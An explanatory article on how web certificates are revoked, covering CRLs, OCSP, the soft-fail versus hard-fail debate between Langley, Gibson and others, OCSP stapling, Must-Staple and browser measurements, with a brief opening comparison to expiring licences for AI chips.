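# Certificate Revocation on the Web, Short-Lived Certificates, and Expiring Licences for AI Chips

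## How certificates are issued, checked and revoked

A digital certificate is a signed statement that binds a public key to a name, such as a website's domain, between two dates. Browsers check one whenever they open an encrypted ("https") connection, and they trust organisations called certificate authorities (CAs) to sign them. A certificate stops working when its end date passes or when the CA revokes it, which means cancelling it early. Expiry requires no message, but revocation works only if notice reaches every browser, and for about two decades there was no dependable way to deliver it. The web industry has responded by rebuilding the delivery system and making certificates expire sooner. Proposals for governing AI chips involve the same choice, since a regulator or manufacturer could sign permits that expire, or keep the power to cancel permits that would otherwise last.

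### One website, its key and its certificate

Suppose a shop opens a website at shop.example. Its server generates a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. The server keeps the private key and sends the public key to anyone who connects. A browser can use the public key to check that a signature was made with the private key. When a visitor connects, the server proves that it holds the private key by signing part of the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in the protocol that encrypts web traffic. An impostor could do the same with their own key pair, so the browser also needs evidence that the public key it received belongs to shop.example.

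The shop gets that evidence from a CA. It sends a signing request containing its public key and domain name, and the CA makes it prove control of the domain, for instance by placing a value of the CA's choosing on the site. At Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues certificates free of charge, software handles the whole exchange. As Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* lays out, the CA verifies two signatures on the request: one from the site's new private key, and one from an account key that it has already authorised for the domain. It then issues the certificate and submits it to public Certificate Transparency logs, where anyone can see which certificates exist for which names. Renewal repeats the process from the start. At no point does the CA need the private key, and the industry's rulebook, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, forbids a CA to generate one for a website.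 (The Forum is the body in which CAs and browser makers agree on common rules.)

Web certificates follow a format named X.509, which dates from 1988. The internet standard for it, by Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, sets out the fields. The ones that matter for revocation are:

- the issuer, meaning the CA that signs, and a serial number that this CA uses only once;
- the subject's name and public key;
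- two dates, notBefore and notAfter, which bound the validity period;
- extensions, among them the web addresses at which a browser can find out whether the CA has revoked the certificate;
- the CA's signature over all of the above.

A browser comes with a store of root certificates, which belong to the CAs its maker has decided to trust. Under the Forum's rules, a root certificate lasts between roughly 8 and 25 years, and its key may not sign website certificates directly. Instead, the root key signs a certificate for a subordinate CA, and the subordinate CA signs the one for shop.example. The browser checks the signature and the start and end dates of each certificate in this chain until it reaches a root in its store.

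Distributing trust to browsers in this way is fairly easy. Schanck, who works on Firefox at Mozilla, points out in *Clubcards for the WebPKI* that a store of roots takes up a few megabytes and seldom changes. It can therefore be included in ordinary software updates. Withdrawing trust from individual website certificates is harder because there are so many of them. Schanck counted over 900 million valid certificates in November 2024 and over 8 million revoked ones.

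### What expiry does, and what it leaves undone

A browser rejects a certificate once its notAfter date has passed. This check needs only the browser's clock and the certificate, so it works even if the CA is offline or an attacker controls the network. A thief who has copied the private key cannot postpone the date, because the CA's signature covers it.

How much protection this gives depends on how far off the expiry date is. The CA/Browser Forum (2026) limits website certificates issued since 15 March 2026 to 200 days, down from 398. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 days in March 2029. A CA may also reuse an earlier check of domain control when it issues a certificate. Under the present limits, the check can be up to 200 days old and the certificate can last another 200, so a browser may accept a name based on a check made about 400 days earlier. From March 2029, the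 limits will be 10 days for the check and 47 for the certificate, or 57 in total.

A certificate may need to be revoked before its 200 days are up. Someone who steals the shop's private key can impersonate the shop to any visitor whose traffic they can redirect. A CA can mistakenly certify a domain for someone who does not control it. The shop can sell shop.example and still hold a working certificate for a domain it no longer owns. Other reasons are administrative, such as a company changing its name or replacing a certificate that contains a formal error. The Forum sets the CA's deadline for revocation according to the case, and each case has a reason code, a short label that the CA can publish with the revocation.

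| What has happened | Reason code | CA must revoke within |
|---|---|---|
| The CA gets evidence that someone has compromised the private key | keyCompromise | 24 hours |
| The CA's check of domain control turns out to be unreliable | superseded | 24 hours |
| The holder asks for revocation and gives no reason | none | 24 hours |
| The certificate breaks the industry's rules in some other way | superseded | 5 days |
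| The holder has lost the legal right to the domain | cessationOfOperation | 5 days |
| The holder misused the certificate, or it contains inaccurate information | privilegeWithdrawn | 5 days |

Mozilla, which runs its own root store, adds a rule for stolen keys. If the person reporting the theft can show that they have the private key, the CA must revoke every certificate that uses it, including those held by other people. If they cannot, the CA may revoke only the reporter's own certificates until it has verifiable evidence. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons* illustrates the need for this rule with an attack. Alice leaves her signing request on a public code site, which is harmless in itself because the request contains no secret. Eve copies it and obtains a certificate for her own domain containing Alice's public key, which is possible because CAs don't have to make applicants prove that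 they hold the private key. Eve then reports the key as stolen. If the CA accepted her report without proof, it would also revoke Alice's certificate and take her site offline. Anyone designing a power to revoke has to decide who may trigger it and what proof they must give, or people could use it to shut others down.

Reason codes are less useful than they could be because roughly half of revocations lack one, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, a 2025 account of Firefox's revocation checking. The tools CAs offer give no reason by default, and Mozilla suspects that some of the missing codes conceal security problems the owner did not want to disclose. A browser therefore cannot safely skip revocations that appear to be administrative.

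### Certificate revocation lists

The older way to publish revocations is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed and dated list of the serial numbers of certificates that a CA has revoked. For shop.example, it works as follows.

1. When the CA first signs the certificate, it writes into an extension the web address where it publishes its CRL.
2. The shop reports a stolen key. The CA confirms the report and records the serial number and the date of revocation.
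3. In its next CRL the CA includes an entry with that serial number and date, and ideally a reason code. It stamps the list with two times, thisUpdate (when it issued this list) and nextUpdate (the latest time by which it will issue another), and signs the whole.
4. A browser that meets the certificate reads the address, downloads the list, verifies the signature and the dates, and looks for the serial number. If the number is there, the browser should refuse the connection.

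Because the CA signs the list, any server can store and deliver it. A device can also keep a copy and check it without a network connection, an advantage that D'Onghia, Berbecaru and Lioy (2026) note in *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* when comparing the two methods.

A browser has no obvious reason to fetch a new list before the one it holds reaches its nextUpdate time, so if the CA records a revocation an hour after issuing that list, the browser can miss it until then. Cooper says that notice of a revocation isn't reliable until all the lists now in circulation are due for replacement, which may take an hour, a day or a week depending on the CA. The Forum requires CAs to issue a new list within 24 hours of any revocation. When there are no new revocations, a CA must still issue a list at least every seven days if all its certificates also carry an address for online queries, and at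 least every four days otherwise.

Lists also grow, because a CA must keep each entry at least until the certificate expires. A mass revocation therefore enlarges the list for the rest of the affected certificates' validity periods. The standard allows "delta" CRLs, which contain only the changes since an earlier full list, but software can conform to the standard without supporting them. CAs may also split a list into parts.

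Besides the revocation date, a CRL entry can include an invalidity date, when the key is known or suspected to have been compromised. This can be much earlier than the revocation date, and the gap between them would show how long the key was open to misuse before the CA acted. The gap is less reliable on the web, because some browser software treats the revocation date as the start of the compromise, so Mozilla tells CAs to backdate that field when they learn of an earlier compromise.

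### The Online Certificate Status Protocol

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which dates from 1999, a client asks about a single certificate instead of consulting the list. The current base version, *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013), describes a client that waits for the answer before accepting a certificate.

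The browser takes the address of the CA's OCSP server, the responder, from the certificate. It sends a request that identifies the certificate by its serial number and by hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the issuer's name and key. The responder returns a signed answer with one of three values:

- "Good" means that the CA has not revoked any current certificate with that serial number. In the base protocol it does not even guarantee that the certificate exists. The Forum has closed this gap for the web by forbidding ordinary CAs to answer "good" about serial numbers they have never assigned.
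- "Revoked" means that the browser should reject the certificate.
- "Unknown" means that this responder has no information, and the browser may try another source, such as a CRL.

The responder can also return an error, for example that it is too busy and the client should try later. Errors are unsigned, so anyone who can tamper with the connection can forge one.

A signed answer contains the same two times as a CRL, thisUpdate and nextUpdate. Before relying on the answer, the browser has to confirm that it concerns the right certificate, that an authorised key signed it, that thisUpdate is recent enough and that nextUpdate has not passed. The protocol allows a fresh answer to each request. A client can include a random number, called a nonce, in its request and check that the answer contains the same number, which rules out a replay of an old answer. But signing a new answer for every visitor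 takes a lot of computation, so responders may instead sign answers in advance and reuse them. On the web, the Forum allows an answer to remain valid for between eight hours and ten days.

*The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments* (Ito, Wilson and colleagues, revised July 2026) favours reusing answers. It requires clients to store valid answers, advises them to leave out the nonce, and has them judge freshness by the clock. In its example, an answer is signed at 01:00 on 19 March and is valid until 01:00 on 21 March. A client that asks on 20 March receives this answer, already a day old. If the CA had revoked the certificate at 02:00 on 19 March, a browser holding the earlier "good" answer could have kept accepting the certificate for another 47 hours. How much fresher OCSP is than a CRL therefore depends on the dates the CA sets, and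 a CA that signs ten-day answers loses most of the advantage.

### What the checks cost

In 2025 Mozilla counted about 3,000 active CRLs from all the CAs in its root store, totalling 300 MB. A browser would have to download all of them repeatedly to have complete and current information. In 2014 Netcraft's *Revoke the time is nigh* reported that CRLs totalled more than 100 MB and that several timed out or took over a minute to download, even on a fast connection, although the Forum's rules called for a response within ten seconds. The largest, at 11 MB, belonged to the US Treasury and had more than 200,000 entries, but it served only one publicly accessible certificate.

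A browser could fetch only the list that covers the site being visited, which is far less data. But it would still download thousands of irrelevant serial numbers to check one, while the user waited. Both problems eased only when browser makers began to compress revocation data and distribute it themselves.

An OCSP exchange is tiny by comparison, but it delays the connection and weakens privacy. Mozilla found that OCSP requests held up the TLS handshake by a median of 100 milliseconds, before any of the page could load. The request also reveals to the CA which site the user is about to visit. Browsers usually send it over unencrypted HTTP, so everyone on the network path can read it too. Privacy was the main reason Let's Encrypt later gave up OCSP in favour of CRLs. Downloading a CRL reveals much less, because it doesn't show which of the CA's many certificates the user has encountered.

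The most quoted figure for the cost of revocation comes from the Heartbleed bug of April 2014. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library used by many web servers, that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including private keys. Operators had to assume that their keys had been stolen. Cloudflare, a company that sits between websites and their visitors and manages certificates for its customers, replaced and revoked all of those certificates. One CRL belonging to its main CA, GlobalSign, grew by almost 134,000 certificates, according to Netcraft's *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami* (2014).

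Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014) reported that GlobalSign's revocation list then grew from about 22 KB to 4.7 MB, and that browsers downloading it produced around 40 gigabits per second of new traffic. At an assumed price of $10 a month for each megabit per second, that traffic would add $400,000 to GlobalSign's monthly bandwidth bill. At the published prices of Amazon's delivery network, the figure would be $952,992.

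The $400,000 is an estimate of what GlobalSign would have paid, though later writers tend to cite it as money that a CA did pay. Cloudflare, which was already delivering GlobalSign's revocation data, carried the extra traffic at no extra charge. The estimate also assumes that the spike would last all month, and it comes from a post in which Cloudflare offered to help other CAs with the same problem. Cloudflare's later account, *Heartbleed revisited*, does describe major disruption to the company's own caching systems, and traces the downloads mostly to Microsoft Windows machines. The episode shows that the cost of distributing a CRL depends roughly on its size multiplied by the number of clients that fetch it, and that both can jump on the day when revocation matters most.

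### The exposure window

The purpose of all this machinery is to shorten the time during which browsers still accept a stolen or withdrawn credential. That time is the exposure window, and it has three parts:

- **Noticing (N):** from the theft, or the mistaken issuance, until someone who can act on it finds out.
- **Publishing (P):** from that moment until the CA has put out a signed statement that the certificate is revoked.
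- **Reaching (R):** from publication until a given browser has the statement and applies it.

Expiry puts a ceiling on the sum. If E is the time from the theft to the certificate's end date, the window is

W = min(N + P + R, E).

Suppose a thief copies the key to a certificate that has 150 days left. The shop notices after 30 days, and the CA publishes the revocation one day later. If a browser stored a "good" OCSP answer just before then, with the longest life the rules permit, ten days, it will accept the certificate until day 41. With eight-hour answers, the shortest the rules permit, it would stop early on day 32. Shorter answers help, but in both cases 30 days pass before anyone knows the certificate needs to be revoked. If the shop never notices, the thief can use the certificate for the full 150 days, however the CA runs its revocation lists and OCSP responders.

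CRLs and OCSP affect only R. A CA can reduce R by issuing CRLs more often or by signing OCSP responses that expire sooner, but both require more traffic and more signatures.

P depends on people and procedures. The 24-hour and five-day deadlines are meant to limit it, but CAs have missed them because revoking a certificate before the customer has installed a new one takes the customer's site down. In one incident, recorded in the *DigiCert* thread on Mozilla's public tracker, several large customers of the CA DigiCert could not replace their certificates within 24 hours. DigiCert asked the people who run Chrome's root programme how they would view a delay. They replied that they expected CAs to follow the rules and had no authority to grant exceptions. DigiCert revoked late. Since December 2025 every CA has had to declare that it maintains a plan for mass revocation and tests it each year.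 Even a willing and well-equipped company can take more than a week to revoke its certificates. Cloudflare finished its revocations eleven days after the Heartbleed bug became public.

N is the hardest to shorten. A domain's owner can find wrongly issued certificates by watching Certificate Transparency logs for ones they never requested. The logs don't reveal a copied key, because the thief uses the genuine certificate and no new entry appears. Until someone notices the theft, only the certificate's expiry date limits the damage.

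The formula also assumes that R is finite, meaning that the browser eventually receives notice of the revocation and acts on it, which was often untrue. ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) noted that browsers had long tended to accept a certificate when the CA failed to answer a revocation check. An attacker who could block the check could therefore keep a revoked certificate in use until it expired.

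## Why browsers accepted certificates when the revocation check failed

When a browser asks a CA whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no usable answer, it can either reject the certificate, which is called hard-fail, or accept it, which is called soft-fail. According to *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015), the X.509 standard gives the certificate the status "undetermined" but does not say what the browser should do next. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* names hard-fail as the goal wherever possible, but Firefox soft-failed by default on OCSP checks, as did almost every other browser.

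The two policies differ only when the answer is missing or invalid, since a signed "revoked" answer should block the site under either.

### Why browser makers avoided hard-fail

Mozilla tried hard-fail early on. OCSP was off by default in Firefox 2, but if a user switched it on, the browser refused any site whose responder it could not reach. Gutmann (2012), in *State of SSL-brokenness*, recounts that users misunderstood the obscure error message and thought that services such as FedEx were down. Internet Explorer 7 and Opera 9 allowed connections when the responder was unreachable. Mozilla later turned OCSP on by default, as jgmyers had requested years earlier in *enable OCSP by default*. By then it had added a "graceful failure" mode, and it left strict checking as an unticked box in the preferences. Nightingale, who worked at Mozilla, explained in 2008 that hard-fail "creates a fair bit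 of messy for the web as it currently is".

Much of the problem came from the responders. Mozilla's developers and several CAs argued about whether to require an OCSP response by default in *Why is security.OCSP.require option set to false by default* (Stradling, Nigg, Nightingale and others, 2009). One participant said that some CAs could answer only one or two requests a second, and that Mozilla's add-ons site had gone down because its CA could not keep up. Stradling, who worked for the CA Comodo, replied that this was not typical, since Comodo answered many hundreds of requests a second and VeriSign claimed to handle over a billion a day.

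But a browser has to work with the worst CAs as well as the best. When Mozilla tested hard-fail, too many sites became unreachable. Site owners and users blamed Firefox because the same sites worked in Internet Explorer, so the strictest browser can lose users even when it is right. As late as 2024, dveditz reported in *Implement "less strict" OCSP revocation setting* that some sites regularly looked broken in Firefox and fine in Chrome, because only Firefox checked OCSP and the CAs had revoked the certificates for minor technical reasons.

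The 2009 discussion also included a case in which soft-fail left users exposed. Security researchers had obtained bogus certificates from a CA named ipsCA by exploiting the way it handled null characters in names, and someone had since given out a private key. ipsCA had revoked nine such certificates and added them to its CRL, but Firefox did not fetch CRLs from the addresses in certificates. ipsCA had also removed its faulty OCSP server from the internet's address system, so Firefox's OCSP checks got no answers, and Firefox treated the missing answers as harmless. Mozilla could have stopped trusting ipsCA, but that would have broken the sites of about 6,000 certificate holders.

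On hotel and airport networks, the revocation check could fail even when the responder was working. These networks often show a login page, known as a captive portal, and block all other traffic until the user pays or accepts the terms. If the login page uses https, a hard-failing browser cannot open it without reaching the responder, and it cannot reach the responder until the user has logged in. In *Unable to complete wireless network connection if OCSP is turned on*, ckannan describes having this problem at an airport with Firefox 2.

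Hard-fail would also have given attackers a new target. In *Handling OCSP check failures*, Tiemann (2010) drew on his experience as chief technology officer of the CA DigiCert to warn that anyone who overloaded a CA's responder could cut users off from all of that CA's customers at once. Small CAs would need a global network of servers to withstand such an attack. He thought treating a failed check as "revoked" was worse than treating it as "good", because only a tiny minority of certificates are revoked.

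Markham (2011), in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, reported from Mozilla that large websites had servers that could withstand constant attacks, but few if any CAs had responders that could. The owners of these sites said they would seriously consider requesting certificates without an OCSP address if Firefox adopted hard-fail. Hard-fail might therefore have led the most popular sites to drop OCSP.

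Google faced the problem as both a browser maker and a website owner. Chrome used to hard-fail for sites that used HSTS, a setting that tells browsers to connect to a site only over https. Google wanted to use HSTS for more of its own services. Langley (2011) announced in *Revocation check failures for HSTS sites* that Chrome 12 would stop doing this, because Google would not let a failure at its CA take those services offline.

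### What a 0.1% failure rate would mean

A small failure rate is enough to make hard-fail very disruptive. Suppose that 0.1% of OCSP checks fail for innocent reasons, which is an illustrative figure and not a measurement. Applied to the billion daily checks that VeriSign claimed in 2009, it gives

1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000,000 blocked connections a day.

If 0.1% of fresh checks failed, hard-fail would block less than 0.1% of all connections, because browsers store and reuse answers. If one connection in ten needed a fresh check, hard-fail would block one connection in 10,000. But a single page can need several checks because it may load images and scripts from many servers. If a page needed 20 fresh checks and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%.

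Now suppose that in one check in a million, an attacker presents a revoked certificate and blocks the CA's answer. Hard-fail would stop 1,000 attacks a day but also block about a million harmless connections, so only about one warning in 1,000 would be genuine. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* points out that false warnings teach people to click through the real ones.

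Failures also tend to come in clusters. A responder that works 99.9% of the time could be down for almost nine hours in a row once a year, and hard-fail would block every site that needed a fresh answer from it. A 2011 ImperialViolet post described a hypothetical case in which VeriSign corrupted its revocation database and needed six hours to rebuild it. The post argued that such an outage would make site operators reconsider using HTTPS at all.

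### Langley's argument against soft-fail

Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, argued on his blog ImperialViolet between 2011 and 2014 that browsers should stop making online revocation checks, because hard-fail was impractical and soft-fail was useless.

Langley began by sending browsers' traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that passed on HTTPS connections but answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8, Firefox 3.6 and Chrome on Windows all opened the site. Internet Explorer showed no sign of a problem. Firefox removed the mark it normally gave to extended validation (EV) certificates, for which the CA verifies the holder's identity more thoroughly, but Langley missed the change until a reader pointed it out. Chrome displayed a warning symbol that he expected most people to ignore.

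Langley set out his broader argument most fully in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (ImperialViolet, 2014). A stolen key works only against visitors whose traffic the thief can intercept or redirect, so he considered where someone could do that.

The attacker is usually near the user, perhaps running a fake Wi-Fi access point or working at an internet provider. All of the user's traffic passes through the attacker, including the OCSP request. If the attacker drops the request, the browser gets no answer and, under soft-fail, accepts the revoked certificate. The attacker needs to block the check only during the attack. Anyone who controls a device's network connection can use the same method to keep a revocation notice from reaching it.

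A government that controls the cables into and out of a country can block OCSP requests nationwide as easily as an attacker in a café can block them locally. Langley's example was Syria intercepting connections to Facebook.

Other attackers might see the traffic to a website but not the traffic to its CA. If they run part of the internet's backbone, they can probably get both, because they could capture the OCSP requests by feeding false routing information to the user's internet provider (Langley, 2012, *State of SSL-brokenness*).

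In 2011 Langley thought revocation would work against an attacker close to the website's server, because the attacker could not stop users from receiving the CA's "revoked" answer. By 2012 he had noticed that someone who intercepts all of the site's traffic can often pass a CA's check of domain control. The attacker can then replace the stolen certificate with a new one for a new key. If the owner has that one revoked, the attacker can go to another CA.

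The last attacker controls the domain's entry in the DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, for example after deceiving the company that registers the domain. This attacker can also obtain new certificates or reuse an old answer from the CA. Suppose the CA signs a "good" answer on 1 June that is valid until 8 June. The attacker, who already has the key, saves a copy. The CA revokes the certificate on 2 June, and on 3 June the attacker redirects the domain to their own server. That server uses a feature called OCSP stapling to send the saved answer along with the certificate. The signature is genuine and the dates are current, so a browser that relies on the answer can keep accepting the certificate until 8 June. Langley noted that owners usually discover and reverse a DNS hijacking sooner than that.

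Only the attacks near the user and at national level depend on soft-fail. Hard-fail would not stop an attacker who replays a saved answer, because the browser receives a valid reply, or one who obtains a new certificate that nobody has revoked yet. These two attacks show the limits of revocation itself. The argument about new certificates is also weaker now, because the site's owner may spot them in Certificate Transparency logs.

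Langley weighed the weak protection against the delay that checks caused. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) gave the median time for a successful OCSP check as about 300 milliseconds and the mean as nearly a second, which implies that a minority of checks took much longer than the rest. Mozilla put the possible delay from a failed check at up to 15 seconds when a network blocked the request. In *Unresponsive OCSP server should not kill page load*, johnath described an earlier case in which pages on Mozilla's add-ons site hung for a few minutes.

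In a 2012 post, Langley compared soft-fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". He also announced that Google planned to turn off online checks in Chrome and send browsers a list of selected revocations instead, though it had not decided what to do about EV certificates.

### What browsers checked in 2015

Liu and colleagues measured how far browsers had moved from the textbook procedure. They built 244 test websites, each with a different certificate set-up, using chains with zero to three subordinate CAs. They revoked certificates at different points in the chain and published the status by CRL, OCSP or both. In other tests, they made the status unavailable by using a server name that did not exist, having the server return an error page or not respond, or having the responder answer "unknown". They ran the tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system with default settings.

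The table gives the results for the website's own certificate.

| Browser | Detected a revocation published by CRL | Detected a revocation published by OCSP | Response when the status was unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44, desktop | EV certificates only | EV certificates only | Accepted (not tested on Linux) |
| Firefox 40, desktop | No | Yes | Accepted |
| Opera 12 and 31 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
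| Safari 6 to 8 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Internet Explorer 7 to 9 | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Internet Explorer 10 | Yes | Yes | Asked the user |
| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| Mobile browsers from Apple, Google and Microsoft | No | No | Accepted |

Internet Explorer 11 is the exception to Langley's statement that everyone soft-fails, but it still accepted the certificate if the responder answered "unknown". Some browsers were stricter about a subordinate CA's certificate than about the website's. Safari, for example, refused the connection if it could not get the CRL covering the first subordinate CA. Liu and colleagues found no browser that made every check and rejected the certificate whenever the status was missing.

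They also concluded that no mobile browser checked revocation at all, which goes slightly beyond their evidence. They left out Firefox for Android because they could not install their test root certificate in it. A year earlier, GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed* had reported that Firefox for Android did check. Still, the browsers built into phones ignored revocation.

Browsers that accepted certificates when the revocation check failed could miss many revocations. Liu and colleagues collected about 5 million valid website certificates from scans of the internet between October 2013 and March 2015, a period that includes Heartbleed. CAs had revoked more than 8% of them. Among the certificates that servers were still presenting, almost 1% had been revoked.

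Liu and colleagues, unlike Langley, favoured hard-fail. They argued that it would warn users of a real risk and lead customers to put pressure on unreliable CAs. They also thought the danger of a single point of failure was overstated, since other companies' servers can keep and serve copies of CRLs and OCSP answers. Those copies would help during an outage at the CA, but not when a hotel's network blocks a guest from reaching any of them. In Mozilla's experience, the browser came under pressure before the CA did.

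Browsers have changed a lot since these tests. According to The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets*, Chrome does not generally make online revocation checks, though organisations can enable OCSP for the browsers they manage. In version 137, Mozilla moved desktop Firefox from live OCSP queries to revocation data stored in the browser.

### Gibson's objections and Langley's reply

The best-known critic of Langley's position was Steve Gibson, who runs the software company Gibson Research Corporation (GRC). He published several pages on the subject in spring 2014, when CAs were revoking certificates in large numbers because of Heartbleed. GRC's *The case for "OCSP Must-Staple"* acknowledges that an attacker can get past soft-fail and proposes a stricter form of stapling as the remedy. In GRC's *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Chrome's CRLSets*, Gibson objected that Langley was rejecting a useful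 check because it was imperfect. Not every attacker can block a check, so turning the checks off removes protection that sometimes works.

His main example was a CRL that the browser already has. A user's computer downloads the list at home, on a safe network. Later the user joins a hostile Wi-Fi network, where an attacker presents a certificate on the list. The computer recognises that the certificate is revoked without sending any request, so the attacker has nothing to block and the check causes no delay.

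Mutton (2014), in *Certificate revocation*, written for the internet security company Netcraft, also argued that an attacker cannot be sure a revoked certificate will work on every victim, because the industry's rules let browsers keep some CRLs for up to ten days. But Mutton showed that this protection was narrow, since browsers generally fetched a CRL only if the certificate had no OCSP address, which was true of just over 4% of valid certificates.

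Langley's reply, ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), was based on that preference for OCSP. A user who has made many OCSP checks may have no CRLs stored. The one exception he knew of was the Windows component that checked certificates for Internet Explorer and Chrome, which would download a CRL once it had stored 50 OCSP responses for the same CA certificate. CAs had reacted by splitting their CRLs into parts to save bandwidth, so even a user who had downloaded one part might not have the part that listed the stolen certificate.

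Langley had the stronger argument for browsers in 2014. Gibson recommended Firefox, but Mutton noted that its latest version had removed the last of its CRL checking, so it could not provide the protection in Gibson's example. Gibson was right that revocation data already on the device is much harder to block. Langley agreed, but replied that this was a case for sending revocation lists to browsers in advance, as Google was doing, rather than asking the CA during each connection. Gibson's further complaint was about the coverage of Google's list, which he said left out nearly all revocations.

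Gibson also argued that hard-fail was practical. GRC had used Firefox's strict setting since its introduction and had never seen it block a site by mistake. At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who needed 50 fresh checks a day would expect about 18 false blocks a year. GRC's checks must have been far more reliable than that, but one company's experience is not enough to predict what would happen to travellers or to customers of the weakest CAs. Mozilla later removed the setting from Firefox's preferences, as a developer told kwilson on its bug tracker, but left it on the advanced configuration page.

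### When the attacker does not control the network

Langley's argument applies to attackers who can intercept the victim's traffic. A soft-fail check can work well against an attacker who can't. Mutton gave the example of a site with a deceptive name, such as paypol.com. Visitors reach it by following links or mistyping an address, so its owner has no control over their connections. If the CA revokes the certificate, a browser that checks will probably get the answer and block the site.

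Signed software is the more important case, and Langley himself made an exception for it. Developers sign programs with a private key so that a computer can verify who made them. Suppose a criminal steals a developer's key, signs a malicious program with it and emails the program to thousands of people. The CA then revokes the developer's certificate. When a recipient opens the file, their computer checks the certificate with the CA over an ordinary home or office connection, and the criminal cannot block the answer.

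The criminal would have to intercept each victim's traffic as well as send the email to get past even a soft-fail check, which is much harder. Langley therefore thought online checks made sense for signed programs and documents. They don't protect someone who opens the file offline, because a soft-fail check accepts the certificate when it gets no answer.

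## OCSP stapling and the Must-Staple flag

An attacker who controls a browser's connection can block its request to the CA. OCSP stapling makes that request unnecessary. The website's server fetches the CA's signed answer in advance and sends it to the browser with the certificate. The browser doesn't have to trust the server for this, because only the CA can produce the signature.

### How a server staples a response

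For shop.example, stapling works as follows.

1. The shop's server asks the CA's responder about its own certificate.
2. The responder returns a signed answer, and the server stores it. Ristić (2025), in *The Slow Death of OCSP*, surveyed several popular CAs and found that their answers all lasted about seven days.
3. A browser connects. Its opening message includes a "certificate status request", a TLS feature that Eastlake (2011), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Extensions*, defines. It tells the server that the browser can handle a stapled answer.
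4. The server sends its certificate and the stored answer (the staple) in the TLS handshake.
5. The browser checks the answer's signature and dates, just as it would if it had fetched the answer itself.
6. Before nextUpdate, the server fetches a new answer to replace the old one.

The browser no longer needs a separate connection, so the delay disappears and a hotel's login page can't block the check. Only the server contacts the CA, so the CA doesn't learn who is visiting the site. The CA's workload also falls, because one server's occasional request replaces a request from each visitor. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of internet standards, recommended for these reasons that all web servers use stapling. But according to the IAB (2017), fewer than 20% of encrypted connections used it at the time. So CAs still had to answer browsers directly. Figures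 that the security blogger Helme obtained from Let's Encrypt in late 2024 put its OCSP traffic at about 137,000 requests a second.

Ordinary stapling covers only the website's own certificate, although a subordinate CA's certificate can be revoked too. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Multiple Certificate Status Request Extension* (Pettersen, 2013) proposed a way to staple OCSP responses for several certificates at once, but few adopted it and the standard is now obsolete.

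The more serious weakness is that stapling is voluntary. Suppose a thief has the shop's key and the CA has revoked the certificate. The thief's server can leave out the staple. Hallam-Baker (2015) explains in *X.509v3 Transport Layer Security (TLS) Feature Extension* that the browser can't conclude anything from this, since an honest server that doesn't support stapling also sends no staple. If the browser then asks the CA, the thief blocks the request, and a soft-failing browser accepts the certificate.

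### Making the staple compulsory

Hallam-Baker's standard lets the browser tell the two cases apart. The site's operator asks the CA to include an extension in the certificate, commonly known as Must-Staple, which means the server will always provide a staple. A browser that requests a staple from such a site and doesn't get one should treat the certificate as invalid. The thief can't remove the extension without breaking the CA's signature.

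This is a form of hard-fail, but it avoids most of the problems that put browser makers off. It affects only sites that have asked for it, and the server can retry for several days to get a new answer before its visitors notice anything. A browser has to get one while the user waits. Mozilla's *Improving Revocation* (2015) reported that browsers' live checks timed out about 15% of the time, which made hard-fail impractical for them.

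Must-Staple doesn't help if an attacker tricks a CA into issuing a new certificate, because the attacker won't ask for the extension. Hallam-Baker acknowledged this and pointed to controls that apply before a CA issues a certificate, such as a DNS record listing the CAs that may issue for a domain.

Firefox began enforcing Must-Staple in version 45, planned for March 2016, with an error page that users could not click past. That month a user asked Chrome's developers what was stopping them from doing the same (osiris... (2016), in *Feature request*). Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, replied that if you turned on stapling in Apache or Nginx, two of the most widely used web servers, you would "serve junk to a portion of your users". He added that many users' computers had the wrong time and might reject a good staple, and that site owners had no way to detect these failures.

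The user answered that site owners should be free to take the risk. Sleevi replied that others would be harmed too, because people who see frequent errors learn to ignore warnings everywhere. His colleague Emily Stark wanted more research first. Chrome offered a milder feature, Expect-Staple, which reported missing staples to the site's owner but still opened the page. By 2019 Chrome's developers had closed the request for Must-Staple as "Won't Fix". They had published no measurements of Must-Staple itself, but independent tests soon supported much of what Sleevi had said about servers.

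### The 2018 test of whether the web was ready

In 2018 Chung, Lok and colleagues tested CAs' responders, browsers and web servers for *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* Of 112.8 million valid certificates, only 29,709 (fewer than three in 10,000) had the Must-Staple extension, and Let's Encrypt had issued 97% of those. Ordinary stapling was much more common, with about 35% of popular sites whose certificates supported OCSP using it.

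From late April to early September, Chung and colleagues sent hourly requests about 14,634 certificates to 536 responders from six cities or regions around the world. On average 1.7% of requests failed, and 211 responders had at least one outage, usually lasting a few hours. One two-hour failure at Comodo left almost 163,000 popular domains without an available OCSP response in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul. Some failures were local and lasted much longer. A responder used by the US bank Wells Fargo returned errors to every request from São Paulo until the CA fixed it at the end of August.

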